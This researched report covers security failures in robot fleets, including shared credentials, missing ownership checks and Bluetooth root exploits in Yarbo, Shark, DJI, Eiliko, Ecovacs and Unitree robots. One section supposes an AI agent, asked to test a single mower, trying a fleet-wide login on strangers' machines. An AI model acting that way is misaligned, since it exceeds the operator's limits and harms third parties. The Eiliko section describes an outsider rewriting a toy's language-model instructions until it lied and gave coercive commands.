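# Insecure robot fleets and the risk from autonomous AI agents

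## How a robot fleet is built and how one flaw can reach every machine

A robot fleet is all the robots that depend on the same maker, operator or control service. Forty carts in one warehouse form a fleet. So do the vacuum cleaners one company has sold to several hundred thousand households, because they all get their commands and software from the same few servers. Robot fleet security overlaps with the security of other internet-connected devices, but robots also move, and many carry a camera, a microphone or a blade. The central concern is fleet-scale compromise, which means unauthorised control of or access to many robots through one flaw or one shared dependency.

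In a case from October 2026, the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet of Eiliko companion toys, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Verge. Azdoufal changed the behaviour of one toy, which a reporter had bought for the test, and said that an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 at once. Researchers in this field often infer the risk to a whole fleet from tests on far fewer machines, because they mostly take over robots that they own or whose owners agree.

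### The parts of a robot system

A robot contains a computer, which often runs Linux, the operating system of most web servers. Firmware is the software stored on the robot that runs its hardware. Designs vary a good deal. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, took apart three consumer products, including a Hookii lawnmower and a Hypershell powered exoskeleton. The lawnmower had a full Linux computer, a laser scanner and its own mobile-network modem, while the exoskeleton had one main board that sent commands to two motor controllers.

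A larger robot runs many small programs. One reads the camera, another plans a path, and a third turns the path into wheel speeds. They exchange data through middleware. The best-known middleware is ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which, despite its name, runs on top of an ordinary operating system.

A new robot doesn't have the household's Wi-Fi password, so during setup the owner's phone connects to it directly, often over Bluetooth, and sends it the password. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) identifies this as the most critical moment in a robot's deployment. In the app for one commercial four-legged robot, the study found that the key protecting the exchange was the same for every user, so a listener nearby could read the Wi-Fi password. Such a listener could be some distance away, since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a range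 of up to about 70 metres for the Bluetooth module in a window-cleaning robot.

After setup, most traffic goes through the maker's cloud, the servers it runs or rents. An account service there records who owns which robot. A message broker passes status reports and commands between robots, apps and the maker. Each robot keeps a connection to the broker open, so an owner can reach a vacuum cleaner at home from another country. An update server sends new firmware over the network, which is called an over-the-air update.

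*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this system into four layers: physical parts, system software and middleware, decision-making, and a top layer of cloud services, fleet data and over-the-air updates. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists seven components, six within the robot and one for all the outside infrastructure. For a fleet, the division between the robot and the outside infrastructure matters more than the number of layers or components. Each robot has its own internal parts, but all the robots in a fleet or region share one cloud, so a fault in the cloud can expose every connected machine at once. A fault in the robot's own software may also be present in every robot, but an attacker still has to reach each one.

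### One command, from the phone to the motors

Two checks provide most of the protection when something connects to the fleet: authentication, which checks who is connecting, and authorisation, which checks what a connected party may see or command. At a hotel, a clerk authenticates a guest by comparing their face with a passport, and the key card limits the guest to their own room. If every key card opened every door, the hotel would have no authorisation, even if its clerks checked passports carefully.

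Suppose the owner of a robotic mower, away at work, taps "return to dock" in its app. The app sends the request to the maker's cloud with a token, a string of characters that the maker issued when the owner logged in. The app should check that it has reached the maker's real server. The server should check that the token is genuine and still valid, and separately that this account owns this mower.

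The command goes on to the message broker, which keeps a separate channel for each machine. The broker should confirm that the sender may write to this mower's channel, and should let each robot and app read only its own channel. The mower should then verify that the command came from the maker's broker, that it is not a recording of an old one, and that remote parties are allowed to give it. The window cleaner that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested failed the second of these checks and carried out identical commands again and again.

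Inside the mower, middleware carries the order to the path planner and then to the motor controllers. Developers have often treated these internal connections as trusted. According to catalogue entries listed in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), the ROS middleware in the MiR family of mobile robots, which are used in fleets, accepted connections without authentication and was reachable from poorly secured wireless networks. The motor controller should reject any command for an unsafe speed, regardless of who sent it, and no remote message should be able to cancel an emergency stop. According to Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*, the researcher Andreas Makris told The Verge that a remote message could cancel an emergency stop on mowers made by Yarbo.

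*SoK*, a review of humanoid robots (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), reduces the checks to a rule for every interface: control who can communicate and what they can send, check that it stays within safe bounds, and keep a record for audit. A buyer can ask a maker how each link that carries a command meets this rule. The answers are more useful than a general assurance of encryption, because encryption protects a command in transit but doesn't check whether the sender was authorized to give it.

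### Root access and shared secrets

Root access is full control of the computer inside a robot. Whoever has it can read stored maps and passwords, watch the camera feed, replace programs and switch off software safety checks. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (August 2026) reported two ways to gain root access on a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree, one of them starting over Bluetooth. The Bluetooth attack required neither pairing nor a password, according to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The Hacker News could not verify which firmware versions contain a fix.

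Root access to one robot by itself affects only one owner, but it threatens the fleet if the robot holds a shared secret, meaning a password or key that is identical on many machines. Yarbo's mowers are the clearest example. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that every unit had the same root password, and that if an owner changed it, the next firmware update restored it. Makris could take control of more than 11,000 machines. Yarbo has since said that it is replacing its remaining shared credentials with separate ones for each device, which it can revoke individually.

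### What a CVE entry and a severity score record

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue with one record for each flaw, so that defenders know they are discussing the same one (CVE Program, *About CVE*). Each record holds an identifying number, a short description and references. Partner organisations around the world assign the numbers. Two records from June 2026 concern Yarbo. CVE-2026-10557 covers message broker login details that were identical for all users and devices, and CVE-2026-7368 covers the lack of any check on which robot a logged-in party may command.

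Most records also acquire a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 count as high and from 9.0 as critical. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, gives the shared login a 9.8 and the missing check an 8.1. Both figures come out of a fixed formula. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable system, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

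$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times V \times X \times P \times U$$

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 if high and 0 if none. The other letters stand for where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what login it requires and whether a user must act. Yarbo's shared login scores high on all three losses, for an impact of 5.87. Anyone on the internet could exploit it (0.85), and the attack was simple (0.77) and needed no account (0.85) and no action by a user (0.85), for an exploitability of 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which is rounded up to 9.8. For the missing check, the attacker needs an ordinary login (0.62 in place of 0.85) and the advisory records no loss of availability, so the sum is 8.01, which is rounded up to 8.1.

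The formula does not include the number of machines a flaw affects. If the shared login had worked only within Bluetooth range, *V* would drop to 0.62 and the score would fall by just one point, to 8.8, even though the attacker's reach would have shrunk from a worldwide fleet to one street. The base score also does not reflect whether the robot carries blades. It ranks flaws by technical severity, so anyone responsible for a fleet has to account for reach and physical harm separately.

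Scores also differ between versions of the scoring system. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the missing check 8.1 under version 3 and 8.6 under version 4.0. *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, attributes the 8.6 to the US government team that filed the record and shows no assessment by NIST. Entries without a NIST assessment will become more common. Submissions to the catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST has stopped adding scores and product lists to every entry. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that NIST also no longer routinely issues its own score when the submitter has supplied one. An entry may lack a score simply because nobody has assessed it.

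### Four routes to a whole fleet

A shared secret is the simplest way for one flaw to reach every machine. Someone who finds the secret in an app or a shop-bought robot has it for every machine that uses it. Hookii's mowers, like Yarbo's robots, shared a secret. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found identical broker credentials across the Hookii fleet and counted 267 connected robots that they could have commanded. The remedy is to give each device its own credential.

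Giving each robot its own credentials does not help if the server fails to check ownership. DroneXL (2026) reported that in February 2026 Azdoufal connected to the servers of the drone maker DJI with the valid token of a single DJI Romo vacuum cleaner, and roughly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded. The broker had authenticated him as a real customer but did not check which devices he was allowed to access. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (2026) reports a similar flaw in Shark vacuum cleaners. A researcher showed that the cloud run by the maker, SharkNinja, accepted one vacuum's certificate, its digital proof of identity, for commands to others in the same cloud region. In 24 hours he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those machines answered a probe, but he took control only of units he had bought. SharkNinja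 said on 21 July that it had completely addressed the flaw. Yarbo's fleet had a shared login and also lacked ownership checks. CISA's advisory warns that removing the shared login would not have been enough, since any one stolen credential could still have given access to the whole fleet.

The update channel is a route into the whole fleet because robots install what it delivers with full privileges. An attacker who controlled the update server could replace the firmware of every robot that checks in, unless the robots accept only signed updates, whose cryptographic signature they verify before installing. A maker cannot simply switch the channel off, because most repairs are delivered through it. Careless updates can also do damage without any attacker. Yarbo's own updates restored the shared root password on mowers whose owners had changed it.

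The remaining route is from robot to robot. A flaw is wormable if it would let one compromised machine compromise the next without human action. The first robot must be able to reach its neighbour, by radio or over a local network, and the neighbour must have the same flaw. How far the attack spreads then depends on how close together the robots are. Sixty robots in one warehouse are all within range of each other, while vacuum cleaners in scattered houses may not be. In the Yarbo, DJI and Shark cases, a person sent commands through the maker's servers, and no robot infected another.

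The routes differ in where an attacker has to be, and in who can make the repair.

| Route | Must the attacker be near the robots? | Where the repair happens |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shared by all machines | No, if it opens a server; yes, if it opens only a radio link | On the servers and on every robot or app that holds the secret |
| Server that fails to check ownership | No | On the maker's servers |
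| Common update channel | No | On the update server, and in the robots' signature checks |
| Spread from robot to robot | Near the first robot at most | On every robot |

From Germany, Makris drove a Yarbo mower nearly 6,000 miles away at a journalist who had agreed to the test. A flaw that works only at Bluetooth range, such as the one in the Unitree G1, lets an attacker take over one robot per visit unless it is also wormable or reveals a secret that works on other robots. The last column matters as much to an operator, because a maker can correct an ownership check for everyone in an afternoon, but a repair on the robots has to wait until each one is switched on, connected and updated.

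### Three ways an AI agent can be involved

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Agents can write programs, study how an app communicates and test what a server accepts, which is much of what a security researcher does. They can be involved in an incident in three ways, which press reports tend not to distinguish.

In the DJI case, Azdoufal set the aim and made the decisions, with help from an AI agent. He wanted to steer a vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). The assistant supplied skill that might otherwise have taken a hobbyist weeks to acquire. Because DJI's system lacked an ownership check, he accidentally gained access to thousands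 of vacuums.

An agent directed by a person does more of the work itself. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave their agent, CAI, only the name of each product. It looked for ways in, tested them and reported 38 flaws across three robots. They call this automated discovery in the abstract, but according to the methods section, a human operator guided the assessment and stepped in when tests reached the makers' cloud servers. Most of the researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, the company that developed CAI.

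Those interventions border on the remaining case, in which an agent acts outside its instructions. For example, an owner might ask an agent to test one mower, and the agent might find a login that works for the whole fleet and try it on strangers' machines because that is a quick way to finish the task. A maker's server cannot tell this apart from a deliberate intrusion, even though nobody meant to attack anyone, and a proper ownership check would stop both. But the person running the agent can also prevent it by restricting beforehand which networks and credentials the agent can use, an option that the victim of a deliberate attack doesn't have.

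## Checking the record on home and yard robots

The public record on home and yard robots comes mostly from individual researchers who bought a product, found a flaw and published it. Press accounts tend to merge what these researchers saw, what they did and what they could have done. "Access observed" means someone read data from robots or received replies from them. "Control demonstrated" means someone made a particular robot act, though taking over one's own robot proves much less than taking over a stranger's. "Control inferred" means the same method should work on other robots, but nobody has tried it on them.

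An attack that works on one robot can be strong evidence that it would work on the rest of the fleet, for example when one server skips the same check for every robot and the robots have no defence of their own. The evidence is weaker where robots differ in model or firmware version, or where an attacker has to stand near each one.

| Case | Access observed | Control demonstrated | Control inferred | Repair |
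|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarbo yard robots, May 2026 | Data from over 11,000 robots | A stranger's mower and a consenting owner's mower | Every connected Yarbo robot | Servers and firmware, in stages from May 2026 |
| Shark vacuums, July 2026 | Replies from about 674,000 vacuums in one cloud region | The second of two vacuums the researcher had bought | Other vacuums in the same region with the same command feature | Maker's cloud, 20 July 2026 |
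| Eiliko companion robots, October 2026 | 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots | One robot that a reporter had bought | The whole fleet | Not confirmed |
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | Camera and microphone feeds | Strangers' intrusions in US homes, then researchers' tests | Other vulnerable models | Partial, through firmware for some models |

### Yarbo yard robots

Yarbo sells a tracked base unit for about $5,000 that can carry a mower, a snowblower, a leaf blower or a trimmer. The attachments all depend on the base unit's computer, so a flaw there affects every product. Andreas Makris published his findings on 7 May 2026 together with catalogue entries for three flaws in firmware version 2.3.9.

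One of the three flaws was a hidden remote-access channel that Yarbo's engineers used for diagnosis. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), the channel was undocumented, owners could not disable it in the settings, and it survived factory resets and ordinary updates. Another flaw was the shared administrator login (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-7414*, 2026). The third left the message broker open enough for an outsider to locate particular robots. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413*, the advisory from the group that issued the entries, warns that the three flaws together allowed an attacker to compromise the whole fleet.

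The shared login has a severity score of 9.8, while the hidden channel scores only 7.2. The second score is lower because it assumes the attacker already has an administrator's login, which reduces one factor in the formula from 0.85 to 0.27. That requirement offered little protection on Yarbo robots because one login opened all of them. Anyone who ranks flaws by score should therefore check whether another flaw on the list removes the obstacle that lowered a score.

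Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported the app's shared broker login to CISA. MITRE's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure Use of Hard-coded Credentials* (2026) includes CISA's assessment from 12 June, which lists no known exploitation but rates an attack as automatable and its technical impact as total.

Hollister (2026) describes two demonstrations in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, an article for The Verge. In the first, Makris took over a mower that was cutting a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick while Hollister watched the view from its camera turn. The article does not say whether the owner gave permission. Makris also showed Hollister owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and coordinates. Hollister visited two owners to check the data, and both recognised their passwords.

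One of them, a retired network architect named Matt Petach, agreed to lend his mower for the second demonstration. Makris took control of it from Germany, both while it was idle and while it was mowing. Hollister then lay on the ground, and the 200-pound machine approached him with its blades off, moving backwards so that its treads would reach him first. It rolled onto his body before Makris changed its direction.

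The test showed that a remote stranger could drive the mower into a person and that nothing on board stopped it in time. Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) concludes that the machine has no built-in protection against obstacles, but the test was a single run in reverse, which is not enough to establish that for forward travel. Makris also said that an attacker could start the blades remotely and release the emergency stop. Hollister reports both claims but describes no test of either, so they remain inferences, though root access makes them plausible.

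Makris drove Petach's mower from another continent, but retellings have confused whose mower it was. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) says he proved his point by letting his own mower run him over, which would have been much weaker evidence.

### What the figures of 6,000 and 11,000 count

The larger figure comes from The Verge. Makris was tracking over 11,000 Yarbo robots worldwide and showed Hollister a map with around 5,400 of them in the United States and Europe. TechSpot says he could view the 11,000 devices' information and puts roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. If both breakdowns are right, Europe had about 400.

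The smaller figure comes from Makris's own report. Fox News cites that report for roughly 6,000 affected robots, while Kaspersky describes them as the mowers he was tracking when his study was published. The study and The Verge's article came out on the same day, so growth in the fleet does not explain the difference. The count in the report may date from earlier in his research, which began in March, but no source confirms this.

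Both figures therefore count robots that Makris could see, not robots that he took over. Press reports blurred the difference. ACS, for example, wrote that the flaw had enabled him to take control of over 11,000 mowers. Hollister watched him control two. That he could have controlled the rest is an inference, though a safe one because the machines shared both the root password and the broker.

The 11,000 figure is a more useful estimate of reach than 6,000, though it may be too low. According to TechSpot, the data came from robots that were connected and running recent firmware, so the count would leave out machines in storage for the season or that nobody had updated.

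### How far Yarbo has repaired its fleet

Yarbo's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann called the core findings "accurate" in a statement on 8 May (Yarbo, 2026). By then the company had temporarily switched off the remote channel and reset the root passwords. The deeper repairs required new firmware, so owners who had disconnected their robots as a precaution had to reconnect them to get the update.

Yarbo first planned to keep remote access for its own staff, provided that the owner authorised it and the access was logged. According to *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor* (Hollister, 2026), Kohlmann had changed this plan by 11 May. Remote access would be installed only if the owner chose it, although a dormant setup file might stay on each robot. By then the new firmware had reached the first 1,000 machines, about a tenth of the number Makris had been tracking.

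Yarbo then published two progress reports. In the first, it said it had retired the shared root passwords and revoked the shared credentials for the remote channel. In the second, it said it had added the missing ownership checks, so that users and devices can send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. Each robot now has its own certificate, which it uses to get short-lived login details. These changes require firmware 3.13.11 and app version 3.18.6. The catalogue entry for the shared broker login still lists an older app version, 3.17.4, as the fix, so owners should check their versions against the newer numbers.

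Evidence for these repairs comes almost entirely from Yarbo. Hollister (2026) reports in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower* that Makris had not yet been able to test the first changes as of 8 May. In July, Kaspersky still found it unclear whether Yarbo had closed every flaw. Neither progress report mentions removing the remote-channel software from the robots. Yarbo does not give owners the new root passwords, which is sensible protection but also locks out independent testers unless the company gives them access. Kohlmann said that Makris might be able to validate the changes.

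An update cannot retrieve data that has already leaked. Because the flaws exposed stored Wi-Fi passwords, Fox News suggests that worried owners change theirs, which they can do without waiting for Yarbo.

Other mower makers have had similar trouble with their servers, including Hookii, whose mower was tested by researchers using an AI agent. In September, Olivier (2026) reported in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* that researchers had found 14 flaws in the services of the mower maker Mammotion. Some exposed personal data, and some let an outsider take control of a machine. An attacker could reportedly have retrieved about 337,000 accounts. Since one customer may own two machines or none, this number is a poor guide to how many mowers an attacker could have steered.

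### Shark vacuums

Each Shark vacuum had its own certificate, the remedy Yarbo adopted after its scandal. The fleet was still exposed because the maker's cloud gave the certificates permissions that were much too broad. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, quotes a tester at the security company Finite State who calls this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

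The researcher, who publishes as tokay0, bought two vacuums and used a certificate from the first to take control of the second. According to Modern Robotics, this control included access to the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password on models with the necessary hardware. Tom's Hardware describes the takeover as working across models, which strengthens the inference that other Shark products are also vulnerable.

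Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* reports that he saw the serial numbers of roughly 1.5 million vacuums, and that 44% of them answered his probe in a way that indicated support for the remote command feature. Some of the rest may lack the feature, and others may have been asleep. He demonstrated control only on his own vacuum. His probe also reached strangers' vacuums, but a reply shows only that a vacuum was online and probably open to commands.

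The count also covers only the one cloud region tokay0 watched, and Modern Robotics notes that the research does not identify which countries' machines were in it. CyberInsider wrote of millions of vulnerable vacuums, which may be true of all regions together, but nobody has measured that. Fewer than 700,000 machines with the feature have been observed.

SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March 2026 but had not fixed the flaw when tokay0 published it on 13 July. The company fixed it on 20 July, so the flaw was public and unpatched for a week. SharkNinja made the fix in the cloud, which protected every vacuum at once without owners having to install anything. There is better evidence for this fix than for Yarbo's, because SharkNinja confirmed it to the review site Vacuum Wars (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026) and tokay0 also lists the flaw as patched.

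Modern Robotics found no public evidence that criminals had used the flaw. This is mildly reassuring at best, because an intruder with a valid certificate would have looked much like an ordinary vacuum to the server, and owners would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Eiliko companion robots

The Eiliko, a talking desktop toy from Energize Lab, has no blades and little ability to move. The danger lies in what it hears and what it tells a child. TechSpot lists more than 31,000 profiles of children, in addition to the 13 million conversations that Sammy Azdoufal could read. The service had built profiles from what people said to the toy, with names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits, and stored them alongside email addresses. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and slow to trust her family, information that would be useful to a swindler. The service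 also kept photographs of children and short sound recordings at web addresses that anyone could open.

The Verge tested whether this access extended to new customers. A reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. The toy told the reporter, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

Azdoufal then demonstrated control of this one toy. After he altered its memory and its language model's instructions, it called the reporter Martha, claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and insisted that the Earth was flat. Some of the language model's safeguards held, and the toy still warned against getting into a stranger's car and declined to link vaccines to autism. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. Such safeguards offer weak protection once an outsider can rewrite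 the model's instructions.

Azdoufal inferred that an attacker could change all 68,000 toys at once. This is plausible because he had access to the whole fleet's data and changed the test toy through the same service. But reading a record and altering a robot require separate permissions, and he demonstrated altering only on the test toy. TechSpot reported on 17 October that Energize Lab would not answer questions about the exposed data, so a repair remains unconfirmed.

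### Ecovacs vacuums and the intrusions of 2024

Researchers carried out the intrusions described so far, but strangers misused vacuums from the Chinese maker Ecovacs in people's homes. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2024 that these intrusions took place in several US cities in late May. According to Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* (2025), the owner of a Deebot X2 in Minnesota noticed it moving and making odd noises, and saw in the app that someone was using its camera and remote control. He assumed it was a software fault, changed his password and restarted the robot. It came back on almost immediately and shouted racial slurs at him while he sat with his wife and son.

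In August 2024, at the hacker conference DEF CON, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that they could gain root access to Ecovacs vacuums over Bluetooth from up to 50 metres away, and to the company's mowers from more than 100 metres. The encryption that should have prevented this used the same key for all devices. The researchers also found that only the app checked the PIN that protects the video feed, so an attacker could bypass the check.

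This talk came more than two months after the intrusions, so the intruders cannot have built on it, as Kaspersky suggested they did. The Bluetooth method also fits the reports poorly, since it would have required someone within about 50 metres of each home in several cities. A weakness in the accounts or the app would fit better, but this too is a guess. The reports are not enough to establish how many homes were affected or how many vacuums the intruders could have reached. They do show that people will use such access to frighten a family, with no apparent profit.

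Ecovacs tried to fix some of the security flaws, with little success according to the researchers. Two later entries give partial information about the repairs. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums deterministic root password* (2025) covers predictable root passwords but lists the affected products only as "unspecified robots", so an owner cannot tell from it whether a given model is safe. CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* covers other flaws, including a predictable key on the wireless link between vacuum and base station, which could have let an attacker send malicious updates. It lists fixed firmware for seven product lines, but the Deebot X2 from the Minnesota case is not among them, so its owner cannot use the advisory to confirm that the robot is safe.

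### What a buyer can learn from the cases

Most of these failures were in the maker's service or in software the maker controlled, where owners could neither see nor fix them. If a Yarbo owner found the shared password and changed it, the next update restored it, and a factory reset did not remove the hidden channel. Shark owners could not have narrowed the permissions on a certificate in SharkNinja's cloud. The family in Minnesota did see the intruder in the app, but changing the password did not stop the intrusion.

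Common advice for connected devices therefore helps less than it seems to. Malwarebytes ends its article on Yarbo by telling readers to change default credentials, but Yarbo's firmware did not allow this. Petach took more care than most owners and kept his mower on an isolated guest network. Makris still drove it, because the commands arrived through servers that the mower had to reach to work. A separate network is still worth having because it makes it harder for a compromised robot to reach the laptops and phones in the house, but it does not protect the robot itself. Yarbo's machines are expensive, so a high price does not ensure protection either.

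Before the purchase, a buyer can also ask the maker whether each robot has its own credentials, whether the server checks ownership for every command, and whether the owner can switch off remote diagnosis. Shark's robots had their own credentials, but its server did not check ownership for every command. The maker should also publish a list of repaired flaws with version numbers, and preferably an outside researcher should have confirmed the repairs. A maker with several published flaws and detailed fixes may be a safer choice than one with a clean record, because a clean record can mean that nobody has looked for flaws.

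Another useful check is what the robot can do without a connection. Yarbo told customers in May that they could keep their machines offline without affecting the warranty. A stranger cannot send commands through the cloud to an offline robot, but the robot also misses fixes, so its owner has to reconnect it whenever the maker issues one.

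## Checking the record on legged and humanoid robots

For most of the home and yard robots, the security flaws were in the makers' cloud services. The published flaws in legged robots are more often in the robot itself, and an attacker usually has to come within radio range or join the same network to exploit them. That makes a worldwide takeover harder but repairs slower. It also means that one compromised robot could walk up to others and take them over, which is hardly a concern with vacuum cleaners.

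Most of this record concerns Unitree, which sells four-legged robots (the Go1, Go2 and B2) and humanoids (the G1 and H1), many at prices universities can afford. Researchers from the security company Darknavy put sales of the G1 alone at more than 50,000, according to heise's *39C3*, a report from a hacker congress in December 2025.

| Disclosure | Class of flaw | Range | Models | State of the repair |
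|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access, March 2025 | Undocumented remote-access service | Internet | All three Go1 versions | Unitree revoked the access token |
| UniPwn, September 2025 | Shared secret and command injection | Bluetooth | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Unconfirmed; updates up to 7 October 2025 did not fix it |
| G1 radio control, December 2025 | Weak authentication, no encryption | Radio | G1 | Only in the next hardware generation, according to Unitree |
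| Go2 middleware, February 2026 | Missing authentication | Same network | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 (EDU) | No confirmed fixed version |
| Go2 user programs, February 2026 | Missing integrity check | The owner's phone, or a program shared online | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | No confirmed fixed version |
| UniBLEed, August 2026 | Missing authentication and ownership check, memory error | Bluetooth, or same network | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Cloud check added July 2026; finder has not verified the September firmware |
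| Go2, October 2026 | Command injection | Network | Go2 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | No confirmed fixed version |

### The Go1's hidden remote access

Andreas Makris, who took control of the Yarbo mowers a year later, and Kevin Finisterre found an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. All three versions of the robot, priced from $2,500 to $8,500, had this service, according to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*. It started automatically once the robot detected an internet connection (SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*).

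Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that a public web interface let anyone who found it see where Go1 robots were and watch the cameras of those online, without logging in. An intruder could drive a robot only if its owner hadn't changed the factory password. The service behind the interface also gave outsiders a path to whatever network the robot had joined.

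Two days after the report, Unitree invalidated the token that gave access to the service, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894*. The researchers could no longer use it to reach every Go1, but the software remained on the robots, and the catalogue entry recommends that owners disable the part that runs locally. Axios called the flaw critical, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) lists a score of 6.6, which is medium.

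### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on a new Unitree robot. All the robots protected this connection with the same key, so anyone who knew it could pose as the owner. The robot then ran text from the setup message as a command with root access, a flaw called command injection. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) listed the Go2, B2, G1 and H1 as affected, and noted that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2.

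The evidence is firmer for the Go2 and G1 than for the B2 and H1. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists tests on Go2 versions 1.0.19 to 1.1.8 and G1 versions 1.30 to 1.4.4, but on neither of the other two models. AHA! still counted all robots of the four models as exposed if they ran the firmware of the time. This is a reasonable inference, because the four models share firmware, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD (2025)).

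It is hard to establish whether Unitree has fixed UniPwn on all four models. In July 2025 the company indicated to the researchers that a fix might take years. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not fixed the flaw. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Benn Jordan, who investigates consumer technology, still got a Unitree robot dog to run commands through its Wi-Fi setup. His robot may have had old firmware, so the demonstration is weak evidence about Unitree's latest version. Still, an owner can't assume that a robot bought in 2025 has since become safe.

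Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics advised owners to keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and to disable Bluetooth. Most owners cannot do the second. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum.

A major public exploit of a commercial humanoid predates UniPwn, which IEEE Spectrum described as the first it knew of. In 2018, researchers infected SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper with demonstration ransomware that disrupted the robots and disabled their factory reset, as IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) recounts.

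### Other flaws in the G1 and Go2

Owners can steer a G1 with a handheld radio controller. The Darknavy team found that the radio link had no encryption and very weak authentication. In a recorded demonstration, they controlled a G1 without its pairing password and without touching it first. Unitree said it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware. No update will help the G1s already sold, so their owners have to control who gets near them.

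*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Shipei Qu of Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its own controller, then rushed at a reporter and swung its fist.

Three catalogue entries followed in February 2026. According to one of them, NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*, the Go2's middleware accepted programs from anyone on the same network without authentication. A planted program ran with root access, but only after someone pressed a particular button on the robot's controller.

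In another entry, the Go2 did not check whether anyone had tampered with the small programs that owners write in the companion app. Owners can also share these programs through a marketplace in the app, and a malicious one could run on any robot whose owner imported it (vuln.today's *CVE-2026-27510*). This would let an attacker reach robots anywhere, but each owner would have to import the program, so the flaw isn't wormable. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) lists a score of 9.6 and credits Olivier Laflamme and one other researcher.

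The remaining entry describes a weakness in Unitree's firmware protection that would let an outsider alter an update and have the robot still accept it. As of 26 February 2026, the weakness appeared to affect every product Unitree sold, but nobody had published a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge (NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026)). Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22294* contained no information about a fixed version.

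The newest Go2 flaw dates from 24 October 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates it 9.4 and reports no exploitation. The score is for an attack over a network that needs no login and little involvement by the user. In the scoring system, "network" can include the whole internet, but a Go2 behind a well-configured router may be much harder to reach. OffSeq's page recommends installing version 1.1.11.5, which supposedly contains the official fix, but the recommendation is labelled "AI-suggested" and the field for the fixed version is empty. Owners should install the newest firmware they can get, but they should not consider this flaw fixed until Unitree confirms it.

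### UniBLEed

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published his results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. He found two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU with firmware up to 1.5.2. One works from the same network as the robot and combines missing authentication with a failure to control where the robot stores an uploaded file (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026)). The other starts within Bluetooth range and exploits a memory error in the Wi-Fi setup (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026)).

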